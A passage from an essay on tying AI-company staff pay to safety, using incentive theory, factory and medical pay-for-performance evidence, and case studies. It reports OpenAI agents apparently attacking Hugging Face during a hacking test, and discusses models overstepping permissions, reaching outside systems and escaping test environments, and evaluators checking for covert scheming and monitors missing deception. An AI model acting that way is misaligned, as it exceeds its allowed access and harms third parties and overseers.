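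ρ·μ(b)·q′(e) = c′(e)

Here μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to her, q′(e) is the extra chance of catching an error from a little more effort, and c′(e) is the added burden of that effort. The error rate p does not appear in the equation, so her effort no longer depends on how good the AI system is. In the example, if the company plants mistakes in 5% of the logs, paying her $25 for each one she finds is enough to make careful checking worth her while. The bonuses average about $1 per log, whether the monitor is wrong one time in ten or one time in a million.

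The remedy fails if checkers can tell which mistakes were planted. Yin and colleagues suggest creating planted mistakes either by altering the AI system's output or by reusing its past mistakes that somebody has since corrected. Past mistakes are harder to recognise as planted because they are genuine, but a company needs a stock of them. Reusing them also rewards checkers for finding the kinds of fault that someone has already found.

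In tests on data from a US election survey and on protein data, a version of the scheme that also chose which items to send to people cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% and 70%, respectively. However, no human checkers took part, because the experiments calculated effort from the theory's formulas. The theory also assumes that all checkers are alike and that the company knows how their effort affects accuracy.

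Paying people to find planted faults suits only part of an AI company's safety work. A colleague could add ten doctored logs to the 200 from an engineer's tests and pay her for each doctored log she found. It is much harder to see an equivalent for the care she takes in writing training code.

### Scores that staff can raise without making a model safer

Evaluation scores largely avoid the problem of rare events because every test run adds information, but they can still be imprecise. If a model fails 3 of 200 runs, the estimated failure rate is 1.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 4.3%.

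A team that chooses the number of runs can also exploit random variation in the results. If the true failure rate is 1.5%, 200 runs have only a 5% chance of showing no failures, but 50 runs have a 47% chance. If the team can run three batches of 50 and report the best, its chance of reporting no failures rises to 85%. A company that pays based on the score therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them.

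Staff can also raise the score without making the model safer, and more runs would not fix this. For example, they might train the model on questions that closely resemble the test, so that it behaves well only on the test. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by how risky they are and how much they distort effort. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) derives a simple version of the theory that leaves out risk.

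Let e1 be the engineer's effort on making the model safer and e2 her effort on raising the score by other means. The company's benefit is f1·e1 + f2·e2 and the score is g1·e1 + g2·e2, so f and g give the effect of each kind of effort on the benefit and the score, respectively. Her effort costs her (e1² + e2²)/2, and she earns b per point of the score.

Balancing cost against pay as before, she chooses e1 = b·g1 and e2 = b·g2. Her choices therefore depend on g and not at all on f. The bonus rate that makes the combined gain of both sides as large as possible is:

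b = (f1·g1 + f2·g2)/(g1² + g2²), or b = (f·g)/(g·g) for short

If gaming raises the score as much as real safety work does but doesn't improve safety, then f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The best bonus rate is 1/2, and the engineer puts 0.5 into real safety work and 0.5 into gaming. The combined gain is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a score that nobody can game. The table shows how the result depends on how much gaming raises the score.

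| Effect of gaming on the score (g2) | Best bonus rate | Real safety effort | Gaming effort | Combined gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

A company that didn't expect gaming and paid the full rate of 1 would do even worse. With g2 at 1, the engineer would put in one unit of each kind of effort, and the cost of the gaming would cancel the whole gain. The formula also assumes that the two kinds of effort don't compete for her time. If they do, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, gaming also makes the real safety work harder.

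Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying that a measure can move closely with the goal and still be a bad basis for pay. For example, a division's earnings and the company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, yet managers paid on earnings will neglect the long term. Similarly, evaluation scores might track real-world safety from one model to the next, but only while nobody earns money from them.

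The time a team takes to fix known faults is easy to game. Suppose a team fixes nine faults in two days each and spends 100 days on a tenth. Its average is 11.8 days, but would be two days if it never logged the tenth fault. The measure also rewards only repairs, so a team that finds no faults can't be marked down for fixing them slowly.

Milestones, such as finishing a secure store for the model's code by June, depend less on luck, but the team can choose easy ones or move work between periods. Gibbons describes how the food company Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, at some cost to the company.

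### When low numbers pay, people may stop reporting

Hiding a problem is worse than harmless gaming because it does damage while improving the measure. If a unit of concealment does as much harm as a unit of care does good, f becomes (1, −1). With g still at (1, 1), the formula gives a best bonus rate of zero. Whether a bonus for few incidents can work therefore depends heavily on how easily staff can conceal them.

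Factories have a lot of experience with safety bonuses. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, estimated that 22% of US manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries or illnesses in 2010. Among manufacturers with at least 250 workers, the figure was 45%. Nearly three-quarters of these schemes rewarded workers for having no reported injuries. Customers may be part of the reason, since the schemes were about three times as common among contract manufacturers whose customers had asked for their injury rates.

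GAO found only weak evidence that such bonuses make workers hide injuries, although many people believe they do. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials it interviewed said the bonuses could discourage reporting, particularly if the injury was minor and the reward large. They expected more concealment when a whole team loses its reward over one injury, because colleagues then have a reason to pressure the injured person.

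GAO also searched ten years of academic studies and found only two that tested whether safety rewards affect injury reporting. Neither found an effect. Only one examined bonuses for low injury rates, and it relied on what nurses in two states remembered about reporting at their workplaces. The other examined rewards for safe behaviour. Researchers seldom have access to workers' medical records, so they can't easily identify those who were hurt but didn't report it.

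A related study cited by GAO makes the experts' suspicion more plausible. It found signs that drug tests after accidents at a large retail chain discouraged staff from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide. So some workers seem to keep quiet when a report could have bad consequences for them. It would be reasonable to expect a bonus to have the same effect, but the studies that GAO reviewed did not demonstrate this.

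Safety incidents could go unreported more easily at an AI company than in a factory. An injured worker knows about the injury, and colleagues may see it happen. A model's attempt to reach a forbidden system may leave only a few lines in a log, and if the engineer doesn't read the log, the incident goes unreported without anyone hiding it. A bonus for having few incidents therefore gives engineers a reason not to check the logs.

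A company also can't tell whether a high count of near misses is good or bad. If reports double after the company appoints a new safety lead, its models might have become more dangerous, or its staff might have become more willing to speak up. A bonus for low counts would discourage reports, while a generous bonus for high counts would encourage trivial ones.

The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), recommends rewarding participation instead. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists examples from OSHA's guidance, such as modest rewards for safety suggestions and T-shirts for members of safety committees. OSHA also favours rewards for identifying hazards and helping to investigate near misses. The engineer could get a small reward for reporting the three odd runs, even if they turned out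 not to matter. This rewards safety activities rather than outcomes, but it gives the company information that a no-incident bonus would suppress.

Most of the studies GAO reviewed suggest that money matters less than how a company treats people who report problems. Three of the four studies on this question found more reporting where workers described a good safety culture, with open communication and serious training. But companies with a good culture probably differ in other ways, and some samples were not random.

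### What BP and Transocean measured

A safety measure can miss the main danger even when staff report honestly. In March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the refinery's very low injury rate gave BP a misleading picture of how well it was preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases.

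Injury rates mostly count events such as falls and cuts, which happen often and which workers can partly prevent by being careful, so a low rate would not have revealed the problems that led to the explosion. It began when operators restarted a 170-foot tower and pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out. The tower's level indicator showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm failed to go off.

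Better information was available. Flammable material had escaped from the same unit's vent stack in eight earlier serious incidents, and neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, investigated them. The CSB found that some workers feared retaliation for reporting safety problems. It also found that staff signed off on safety requirements that nobody had met, so a bonus for completed safety checks would have rewarded false sign-offs.

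The CSB concluded that the refinery's safety goals and rewards focused on personal injuries and workers' behaviour instead of process safety. It also blamed cost-cutting, pressure for production and equipment in disrepair, so the case does not show that the bonus scheme caused the explosion. OSHA likewise concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates and paid less attention to rare disasters.

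Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and starting the Gulf of Mexico spill that Holmström discusses. In its filing on executive pay for that year, the company still claimed "an exemplary statistical safety record". Gilbert and Tracy (2011) reported in *"2010 Safest Year In Company History" Says Transocean* that its executives received two-thirds of their target safety bonus.

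A letter that Transocean (2011) sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission explains how this happened. Safety made up 25% of the bonus, and half of that depended on the number of recordable incidents per 200,000 hours worked. A death counted as one incident, the same as any injury that needed more than minor first aid. The target for 2010 was 0.73 and the result was 0.74, which earned about 97% of the target payment on the company's published scale.

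The other half depended on the potential severity of incidents. If the whole safety bonus paid two-thirds of its target, the severity half must have paid well under half of its own target. So the severity measure reduced the bonus, but only an eighth of the total target depended on it. Weak results on other goals contributed to an overall payout of 44.8% of target.

Holmström's burglary example suggests caution about giving more weight to incidents that do more damage, because the size of the damage can depend on luck that the employee doesn't control. It would be better to separate incidents by the kind of care that prevents them. Gloves prevent cuts, and working valves and alarms prevent explosions, so a refinery needs a measure for each and can't let good glove use make up for faulty valves.

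An AI company could repeat the mistake by using a single count of safety violations. Rude answers and bad medical advice from a chatbot are common, and a team can reduce them quickly. Agents rarely break out of test environments, and different engineers have to prevent it by different means. If the company adds both kinds of violation to one total, a drop in chatbot violations could hide a breakout. Transocean's executives similarly kept most of the incident-rate half of their safety bonus in the year of the explosion. Counting attempted breakouts in tests separately would be more useful, provided the people who earn the bonus don't also decide which attempts count.

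### What a no-incident bonus might have done in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. We can only infer how OpenAI's staff would have behaved if a bonus had depended on a year without incidents.

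Such a bonus might have delayed the discovery of who was responsible for the attack, though it could not have kept the attack itself secret, because the victim had already disclosed it. The people who ran or monitored the test would have been best placed to connect the attack with OpenAI's agents, and they would have lost money by doing so. Without lying, they could have waited for firmer proof or argued that a fault in a test was not an incident under the bonus rules.

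The effect would probably be larger for incidents that no outsider notices. If a model briefly reaches an outside computer and does no visible damage, the company's own logs may hold the only evidence. A team whose members each stand to lose $50,000 has a strong reason to describe the event as a near miss. The company would then disclose fewer incidents and give less detail about them, and its figures would improve without any change in its models.

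However, the staff already hold shares that could fall on bad news, so a cash bonus would add to an existing temptation to stay quiet. Concealment, if discovered, can also do far more damage than the loss of a bonus. Fear of dismissal may matter more than either. thezvi, a newsletter on AI, reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on an outside report about the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was apparently that they had improperly shared information with outside safety collaborators, and thezvi worries that the firings could discourage others from sharing.

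A company could reduce the problem by cutting the bonus only for incidents that staff failed to report promptly. Engineers would then earn more by reporting a breach than by keeping quiet about it. But this would reward honesty about incidents, so the company would still need another way to measure whether its models were becoming safer.

### Could outside evaluators supply the score?

An outside evaluator with no bonus at stake could, in principle, make many of these measures harder to game. It could choose the tests, keep them secret until they are run, count all the runs and decide whether an event was an incident. It could also plant known faults in the logs, which would be difficult for a team to do to itself.

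On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models from inside the company, according to thezvi. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

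Apollo's work comes closest to a usable score. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any such attempt. A board could in theory tie part of a chief executive's bonus to how many of these claims an evaluator confirms, though thezvi mentions no such plan.

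Transluce's work might be more useful for ordinary bonuses, even though it would not produce a score for the models. If an outsider finds that a company's tests miss important kinds of misbehaviour, the company learns that g differs from f in Baker's formula, and that it should pay smaller bonuses for good results on those tests.

The agreements leave OpenAI with much control over what the evaluators see. Sam Altman had pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of that pledge because the engagements are brief, the evaluators cannot read staff's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR's assessment is also narrower than the survey of misbehaviour it had proposed.

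Apollo and Transluce also face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The three dismissed researchers say the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

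These restrictions would matter more if pay depended on the findings. At present, an unfavourable report would embarrass OpenAI's managers. If it also reduced their bonuses, they would have a personal reason to narrow the next evaluator's questions or choose a more lenient evaluator. The company's board would therefore have to set the questions, the access and the evaluator's fee before the work began, and give no control over them to anyone whose bonus was at stake.

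Even a fully independent evaluator would mostly rate a model or a company. Apollo might establish that OpenAI's monitors would miss certain kinds of deception, but that finding would not identify which engineer had neglected the monitors or which manager had refused her more time. An outside rating is therefore a suitable basis for paying the few executives who decide how much testing a release gets, but it would be much too imprecise for setting the pay of the engineer with the three odd runs.

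## What happened when developers and doctors were paid for measured quality

In Hong and colleagues' factory experiment, a bonus for quantity led workers to make more mistakes. Other researchers have rewarded quality instead, mostly with people still learning to build software. Health services have done the same with doctors for much longer, so medicine offers better evidence of what such payments achieve after several years and what happens when they stop.

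### An experiment with 400 machine learning engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each build an algorithm that predicts a person's maths score from the kind of facts that appear on a job application. Each engineer then applied the algorithm to 20,000 people not in the training data. The researchers had those people's real scores from an international survey of adults' skills, so they could calculate how far off each of the 8.2 million predictions was and whether the algorithms underrated women. They also fed in pairs of applicants who differed only in gender, to see whether the prediction changed.

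About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large university, where the job was a graded homework assignment. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, though 31% had worked as software engineers at a household-name company. Another 60 were freelancers with an average of 3.9 years' experience, whom the researchers hired through an online platform.

The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

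| Training data | Help that the engineers received |
| --- | --- |
| Biased | None |
| Representative | None |
| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased | The same reminder, and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative data |

In their registered trial plan of the same title, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased data as a sample of people who fit the stereotype about who is good at maths. If most women in such a sample have low scores, an algorithm will learn to mark women down, including those who are very good at maths.

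The researchers also varied the rewards at random within each group. They planned to set each student one of two pass marks for accuracy and to offer one of two amounts of extra credit for the same improvement above it. The freelancers would compete for prizes and bonuses. Most of the reward in this experiment was therefore course credit rather than money.

The rewards also depended on accuracy, not directly on reducing bias. But the 20,000 people were a representative group, so an algorithm that underrated women lost accuracy on about half of them. Rewarding accuracy would work less well against a fault that affects few people. If an algorithm is badly wrong about 2% of applicants, its average accuracy and the reward barely change. An AI company that paid for a model's average performance would have the same problem with rare but dangerous failures.

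### Better data made rewards more effective

Most of the bias in the predictions came from the biased data, and engineers with representative data produced less biased algorithms. About a third of that benefit arose because engineers with better data worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues conclude that data, effort and incentives reinforce each other, since an extra hour of work achieves more when the data is good.

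A small change to the earlier one-task theory shows why. Suppose a developer's result is q·e, where e is her effort and q is the quality of her data and tools. With the same cost of effort as before and c = 1, she chooses e = b·q. If the company raises the bonus rate b from 0.4 to 0.8, a developer with q = 1 increases her effort by 0.4, and her result also rises by 0.4. A developer with q = 2 increases her effort by 0.8, and her result rises by 1.6, four times as much.

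Real engineers won't follow this formula exactly, but the experiment suggests that a safety bonus will achieve little if engineers lack good tools. The engineer with three odd runs might have to wait two days for computing time to repeat a test, or work from logs that leave out half of what the model did. Her company may do better to pay for computing time and complete logs before paying her a bonus.

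The size of the rewards' effect is much less clear. Cowgill and colleagues' four-page summary gives no figure for the reduction in bias from higher rewards, and refers readers to a longer manuscript for the full results. Cowgill (2026) still lists the study in his CV only as a 2020 conference paper, so the full results have apparently not appeared in a journal. The summary supports the claim that rewards work better alongside good data, but a company can't use it to judge whether a bonus of $5,000 or $50,000 would make a noticeable difference.

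### Why reminders and advice did less than expected

The simple reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by reducing the variance of their predictions. It barely reduced their bias. For example, suppose a woman's real score is 260, and different engineers' algorithms predict anything from 210 to 270, with an average of 240. The bias is the 20-point gap between that average and her real score. If the reminder makes the engineers more careful, the predictions might narrow to between 230 and 250. They would be closer to her real score overall, but their average would still be 20 points too low.

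A reminder to take care before Monday's release could have a similar effect. The engineers might make fewer careless mistakes, but if they all rely on a test environment that can't reveal a fault, they will still miss it.

Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and this group's algorithms were worse than those of the engineers who got only the reminder. This is a problem for any bonus, because the theories of pay assume that trying harder produces a better result. An engineer who doesn't know how to correct a fault may work longer for a bonus and still leave it in place, or make it worse with a correction she has misunderstood.

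Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or scored low on a psychological test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. But the algorithms of two men were more likely to make the same errors than those of a man and a woman, so averaging predictions across genders improved them. A company that pays a second engineer to check the first one's work will likewise gain more if the two tend to make different mistakes.

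### What the experiment can show about safety

Bias is a reasonable stand-in for safety in that developers can easily overlook it and it mostly harms other people. But the researchers had a much easier task than an AI company would. They knew the real score of every person in the test, so they could reward the result they wanted. They also measured that result on people the engineers had never seen, which left the engineers little room to game it. When an AI company releases a model, nobody knows how often it will fail in serious ways, and the company may have to decide on bonuses years before anyone finds out.

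The task was also short and had no competing goal. A student who worked longer on the algorithm might lose some free time, but she would not delay a product launch or reduce the value of her shares. The experiment can therefore show how developers respond when one reward becomes larger, but not whether a safety bonus would still work alongside a launch bonus, the situation Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory describes.

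### Paying student teams for secure code

A more recent study did reward one kind of quality where it competed with another. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) studied 84 students in 14 teams on a software course at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. Each team spent a semester turning a board or card game into a networked multiplayer Android app. Every student could earn up to 20 bonus points on top of the usual 200, enough to raise the final mark by a full grade.

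Eight teams earned the bonus for improving their results on security scanners, programs that search code for known kinds of weakness. The other six earned it for improving their results on a general code-quality scanner. All the teams received reports from both kinds of scanner and discussed them with their instructors, so any difference between the groups should reflect what the bonus rewarded rather than what the students knew about their code.

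The measure for the security bonus was issue density, the number of issues the scanners found divided by the number of lines of code. The course consisted of three work periods, and the bonus for each of the last two was:

bonus = 10·(1 − new density/old density)

The bonus was rounded, and a team whose issue density rose got none. For example, a team that went from 10 issues per 100 lines to 6 would earn 10·(1 − 0.6), or 4 points per member.

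The security teams had a median of 5 issues per 100 lines, compared with 8 in the other teams. If the bonus made no difference, a result at least this extreme on the study's statistical test would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That figure may be too low, because Rass and colleagues assigned four whole course sections to the two conditions after enrolment had closed, rather than randomising individual students or teams. One instructor taught sections in both conditions, which helps, but differences between the sections could still explain some of the gap.

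If the effect is real, it supports the theory of effort substitution. Both groups could earn equally large bonuses, and the teams that could earn theirs for security did better on the security measure. The equivalent at an AI company would be to move part of an existing bonus from one test score to another without raising anybody's total pay.

### Did the students' code become safer?

The main result uses the same measure that determined the bonus, so it is weak evidence that the apps became harder to attack. Having outsiders try to break into the finished games would have been a much more convincing test.

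Issue density can also fall without anyone fixing an issue. A team with 100 issues in 1,000 lines has a density of 10 issues per 100 lines. If it adds 1,000 lines without a new issue, its density halves and it earns 5 points. If it instead fixes 30 of the old issues, its density falls only to 7 and it earns 3 points, even though it has made the code safer.

Some of the fall in density could come from extra code in the security teams. Rass and colleagues write in their abstract that the amount of code grew similarly in both groups, but their regression shows faster growth in the security teams. Between the first and last work periods, it estimates that the code that runs on players' phones grew about 4.5-fold in the comparison teams and 6.9-fold in the security teams. The security teams may simply have built more features, since they averaged 6.5 members compared with 5.3. Students also didn't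 know the exact formula, and deliberate padding seems unlikely.

The scanners are another reason for caution. In a pilot with four small projects, a scanner for general code quality produced 139 of the 187 findings, and one of the two security scanners found nothing. Rass and colleagues gave all findings equal weight because poor code can become a security problem later. In Baker's terms, tidier code would then improve the score a lot, while the company's benefit depends mostly on a few serious weaknesses.

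The formula also rewards improvement from the previous period, which would cause another problem if a company used it year after year. A team can earn a large bonus by cleaning up its own careless code, while a team that was careful from the start has little to improve. Engineers who knew the formula might leave easy faults in place until the first measurement was over. A fixed target avoids this, but it doesn't reward teams for improving beyond the target.

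### Bonuses for finding bugs

Code review, in which one developer looks for mistakes in another's code, is closer to the work of investigating odd test runs. In *A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation*, Bershadskyy et al. (2025) first asked people who work in software how their employers pay for code review. Fixed pay was the most common arrangement, followed by fixed pay plus a bonus that depends on the whole company's results, which one person's review hardly affects.

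The researchers then asked people to mark the faulty lines in a piece of code under one of three incentive schemes. One paid a fixed amount whatever they found, another paid for performance in the way the survey's respondents preferred, and the third imitated the motives of open-source developers, who help others without pay. The differences in performance between the groups were not statistically significant. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect, so it gives a company little reason to adopt or reject such a bonus.

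### Paying family doctors by the indicator

The UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) for its family doctors in April 2004. General practices, typically small businesses owned by doctors, could earn money for their results on more than 150 indicators. An indicator might be the share of diabetic patients whose feet the practice had checked, or the share of patients whose blood pressure was under control. At first, these payments made up 20–25% of a practice's income, a much larger incentive than the 10% safety bonus in the earlier Anthropic example.

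In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme, 11 of which had enough data to compare results with earlier trends. This comparison is important because new clinical guidelines and other programmes were already improving care before the scheme began in 2004. Suppose practices checked 60% of patients in the year before the payments, and the share had been rising by 3 points a year. If they check 69% after one year, the estimated effect is 6 points, because the old trend would have led to 63%. If they check 70% after three years, the estimated effect is only 1 point, because the trend would have led to 69%.

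The table shows the median change for each kind of indicator, in percentage points above or below the earlier trend:

| Kind of indicator | 1 year after payments began | 3 years after they began | 1 year after they ended | 3 years after they ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple checks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex checks, such as diabetic eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
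| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
| Treatments, such as flu vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| All indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The payments had a clear effect in the first year, when 74 of 83 indicators did better than the trend. After three years, only 40 of 72 did. The effect was largest for checks that require a separate appointment or some organisation, and smallest for the outcomes that matter more to patients. A doctor can decide to measure someone's blood pressure, but lowering it also depends on the patient.

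Practices that already did well had less room to improve. The higher an indicator was before the payments, the smaller their effect, with a correlation of −0.77 after one year. For some indicators, the old trend would have passed 100% within three years, so Ho and colleagues left them out of the three-year figures. The old trends for other indicators would probably have slowed too, so the payments may have achieved more than those figures suggest.

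An AI company could run into the same limit if its engineers already review 95% of their test logs, because a bonus for reviewing logs would mostly pay them for what they would have done anyway. The British government came to think that its scheme had this problem, and was paying doctors to maintain quality when it wanted quality to rise. But the scheme was also meant to raise doctors' incomes at a time when practices struggled to recruit, and it did.

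### What happened when the payments stopped

The UK ended payments for many indicators in 2014, and Scotland ended the rest in 2016 while England kept its scheme. Scotland kept collecting the data for three more years, so researchers could compare the two countries. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, found that recorded quality in Scotland fell relative to England on 12 of 16 indicators after one year and on 10 of 16 after three.

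The largest falls were in complex work that doctors recorded by ticking a box, such as planning mental health care and checking diabetic patients' feet. Recorded control of blood pressure and blood sugar also worsened substantially. Rates of flu vaccination and of the use of drugs to prevent blood clots in heart patients did not change. Both involve a prescription or an injection, which a practice probably has to record whether or not it earns a bonus.

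These falls are easier to interpret than the earlier gains because recorded quality had been stable before the payments ended. They also look larger than the gains, but Ho and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures cover different indicators. For 14 groups of similar indicators with data on both changes, the median gain was 1.4 points three years after payments began, and the median loss was 3.9 points three years after they ended.

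A practice could end up with lower recorded quality than if it had never received the payments. Ho and colleagues suggest that the payments may have reduced doctors' own motivation to maintain quality, or that practices had organised themselves around reporting instead of lasting improvement. Randomised trials of payments for treating high blood pressure in the US and for chlamydia screening in Australia also found that improvements did not last after the payments ended.

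AI companies change their bonus goals often, so this matters to them. Suppose a company spends a year paying engineers to investigate every odd test run, then moves the money to a new goal. The British evidence suggests the company shouldn't expect them to keep investigating at the same rate out of habit. It could reduce this risk by building these investigations into its tools or release rules.

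### Better records or better health?

Some of these changes were in what doctors wrote down, not in what they did. The scheme counted patients with no recorded blood pressure as not having it under control. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure and records readings for 80 of them, of whom 60 are within the target. Its score is 60%. If it records readings for only 60 patients after the payments end, and 45 of them are within the target, its score drops to 45% even if nobody's blood pressure has changed.

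Some doctors also appeared to game the measure. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of year, and clustered around the target. A doctor who gets a reading just above the target can measure again or round down. Engineers can game a test in much the same way by rerunning it until the model passes.

Other results are more closely tied to patients' health. Ho and colleagues describe a national study of hospital admissions that good care from a family doctor can often prevent. Admissions for conditions that the scheme covered fell by 2.7% in the first year relative to those for conditions it did not cover, and by 7.7% by the third year. That would be a substantial benefit, and one that is hard to produce just by changing what doctors record. However, other policies at the time also aimed to reduce such admissions, so the payments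 may not have caused the whole reduction.

Another study compared UK death rates from conditions the scheme covered with those in a matched set of other countries, and found no extra decline in the UK. Deaths have many causes and may take years to respond to better care, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. But the result does rule out the idea that the first-year jump of several points in recorded quality soon saved many lives.

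Paying doctors for well-founded medical measures had no visible effect on deaths, which should worry an AI company more than a health service. Doctors had good evidence before 2004 that lower blood pressure prevents strokes, and the indicators generally had wide support in the profession. AI companies have much weaker evidence that a model with a better evaluation score will do less harm once millions of people use it, so they can't assume that paying for a higher score will prevent serious incidents.

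### Effects on work that earned nothing

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that doctors would neglect care that the scheme did not reward. One study followed 19 indicators of unrewarded care and found no change from trend after one year, but a median fall of 1.9 points after three. Simple checks fell by 4.3 points. These declines are modest and come from a single study, but a company that judged its bonus scheme after one year could miss similar ones.

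Patients also reported seeing the same doctor slightly less consistently after the scheme began. In interviews, many staff said they gave less attention to patients' own concerns because they were busy with the indicators.

However, practices became better at recording risk factors and advising people to stop smoking even among patients for whom they earned nothing extra. This fits the case in which k is negative, because a practice that has set up reminders and trained its nurses for one group of patients can easily use them for others.

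England has since changed part of its scheme to pay practices for taking part in national quality improvement programmes, instead of only for narrow results. Ho and colleagues think this may engage doctors' own motivation better, but nobody has yet tested it properly. They also recommend that anyone who introduces such payments measure the effects independently of the data people submit to get paid. An AI company could ask someone outside the bonus scheme to read a random sample of test logs before the payments start, while they run and after they end.

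## How managers and teams can offset a pay scheme

Britain paid its family doctors by a published formula, so a practice could work out what each extra blood pressure reading might earn. An engineer's bonus at an AI company is seldom set so directly. Several people use their discretion to decide what the written scheme leaves open after the board votes on it and before the engineer is paid, and any of them can change what the bonus rewards.

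### From the boardroom to the launch team

Suppose the board of the company with Monday's release wants its developers to take more care. It votes for a team bonus that depends on how often a model oversteps its permissions in 200 test runs, but lets the chief executive's staff set the target. If the true failure rate is 1.5%, the team would earn the bonus 42% of the time with a target of at most two failures, and 97% of the time with a target of at most six. With the looser target, extra care could raise the team's chance of a bonus by only three percentage points.

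Next, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. The engineer found three odd runs, but her manager might class one of them as a fault in the test environment. That would reduce the count to two, which meets even the strict target. Test environments do break, so he could easily be right, and the decision would be hard to challenge. He might also grant an exception that lets the team release on Monday, investigate afterwards and keep its bonus. One exception may do little harm, but if every launch gets one, nobody has to investigate before a release.

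The manager also decides who works on what. If he moves the colleague who understands the logging system to launch preparations, the engineer has worse information to work with. Under the earlier formula, halving the quality of her data and tools halves her effort and cuts her result to a quarter, even though the bonus rate stays the same. The manager later rates her work and recommends people for promotion.

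Colleagues can have a similar effect without a manager's involvement. A reviewer might approve a launch change in ten minutes but leave a request for another safety test for days. People can do this in good faith. A manager whose shares and reputation depend on launches will probably find launch work more impressive, and may sincerely believe he is rewarding the best engineers.

### How promotions can cancel a safety bonus

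In the worked example with two tasks, a safety bonus of 0.4 raised the engineer's safety effort from 0.13 to 0.67 while the company paid 1 for speed. Suppose her manager mostly promotes people who launch on time. The prospect of promotion raises her total reward for speed from 1 to 1.8, even though the written scheme hasn't changed. Her safety effort falls back to (0.4 + 0.6 − 0.5·1.8)/0.75 = 0.13.

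| Safety bonus | Reward for speed, including promotion | Speed effort | Safety effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.47 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

The board would see punctual launches, hard-working staff and no improvement in safety. It might conclude that safety-linked pay doesn't work, even though the manager's promotions had cancelled its effect. Doubling the bonus to 0.8 would restore her safety effort, unless the manager responded by favouring fast engineers even more. In the last row, the manager strengthens the bonus's effect instead. He passes over people who rush, which lowers the total reward for speed to 0.6 and raises safety effort to 0.93.

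To cancel a safety bonus completely, the reward for speed has to rise by the bonus divided by k, which measures how much the two tasks conflict. Here the bonus is 0.4 and k is 0.5, so the reward for speed has to rise by 0.8. If k were 0.8, a rise of 0.5 would be enough. A manager can therefore undo the bonus most easily when k is highest, which is probably in the last week before a release.

The prospect of promotion can produce a rise of 0.8. If a rate of 1 stands for $50,000 per unit of effort, the extra 0.8 is $40,000. A promotion that adds $50,000 a year for four years is worth $200,000, so the engineer only has to believe that another unit of speed effort improves her chance of promotion by 20 percentage points. She can infer this from who got promoted last year, even if her manager never says it.

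### Who makes the decision in practice

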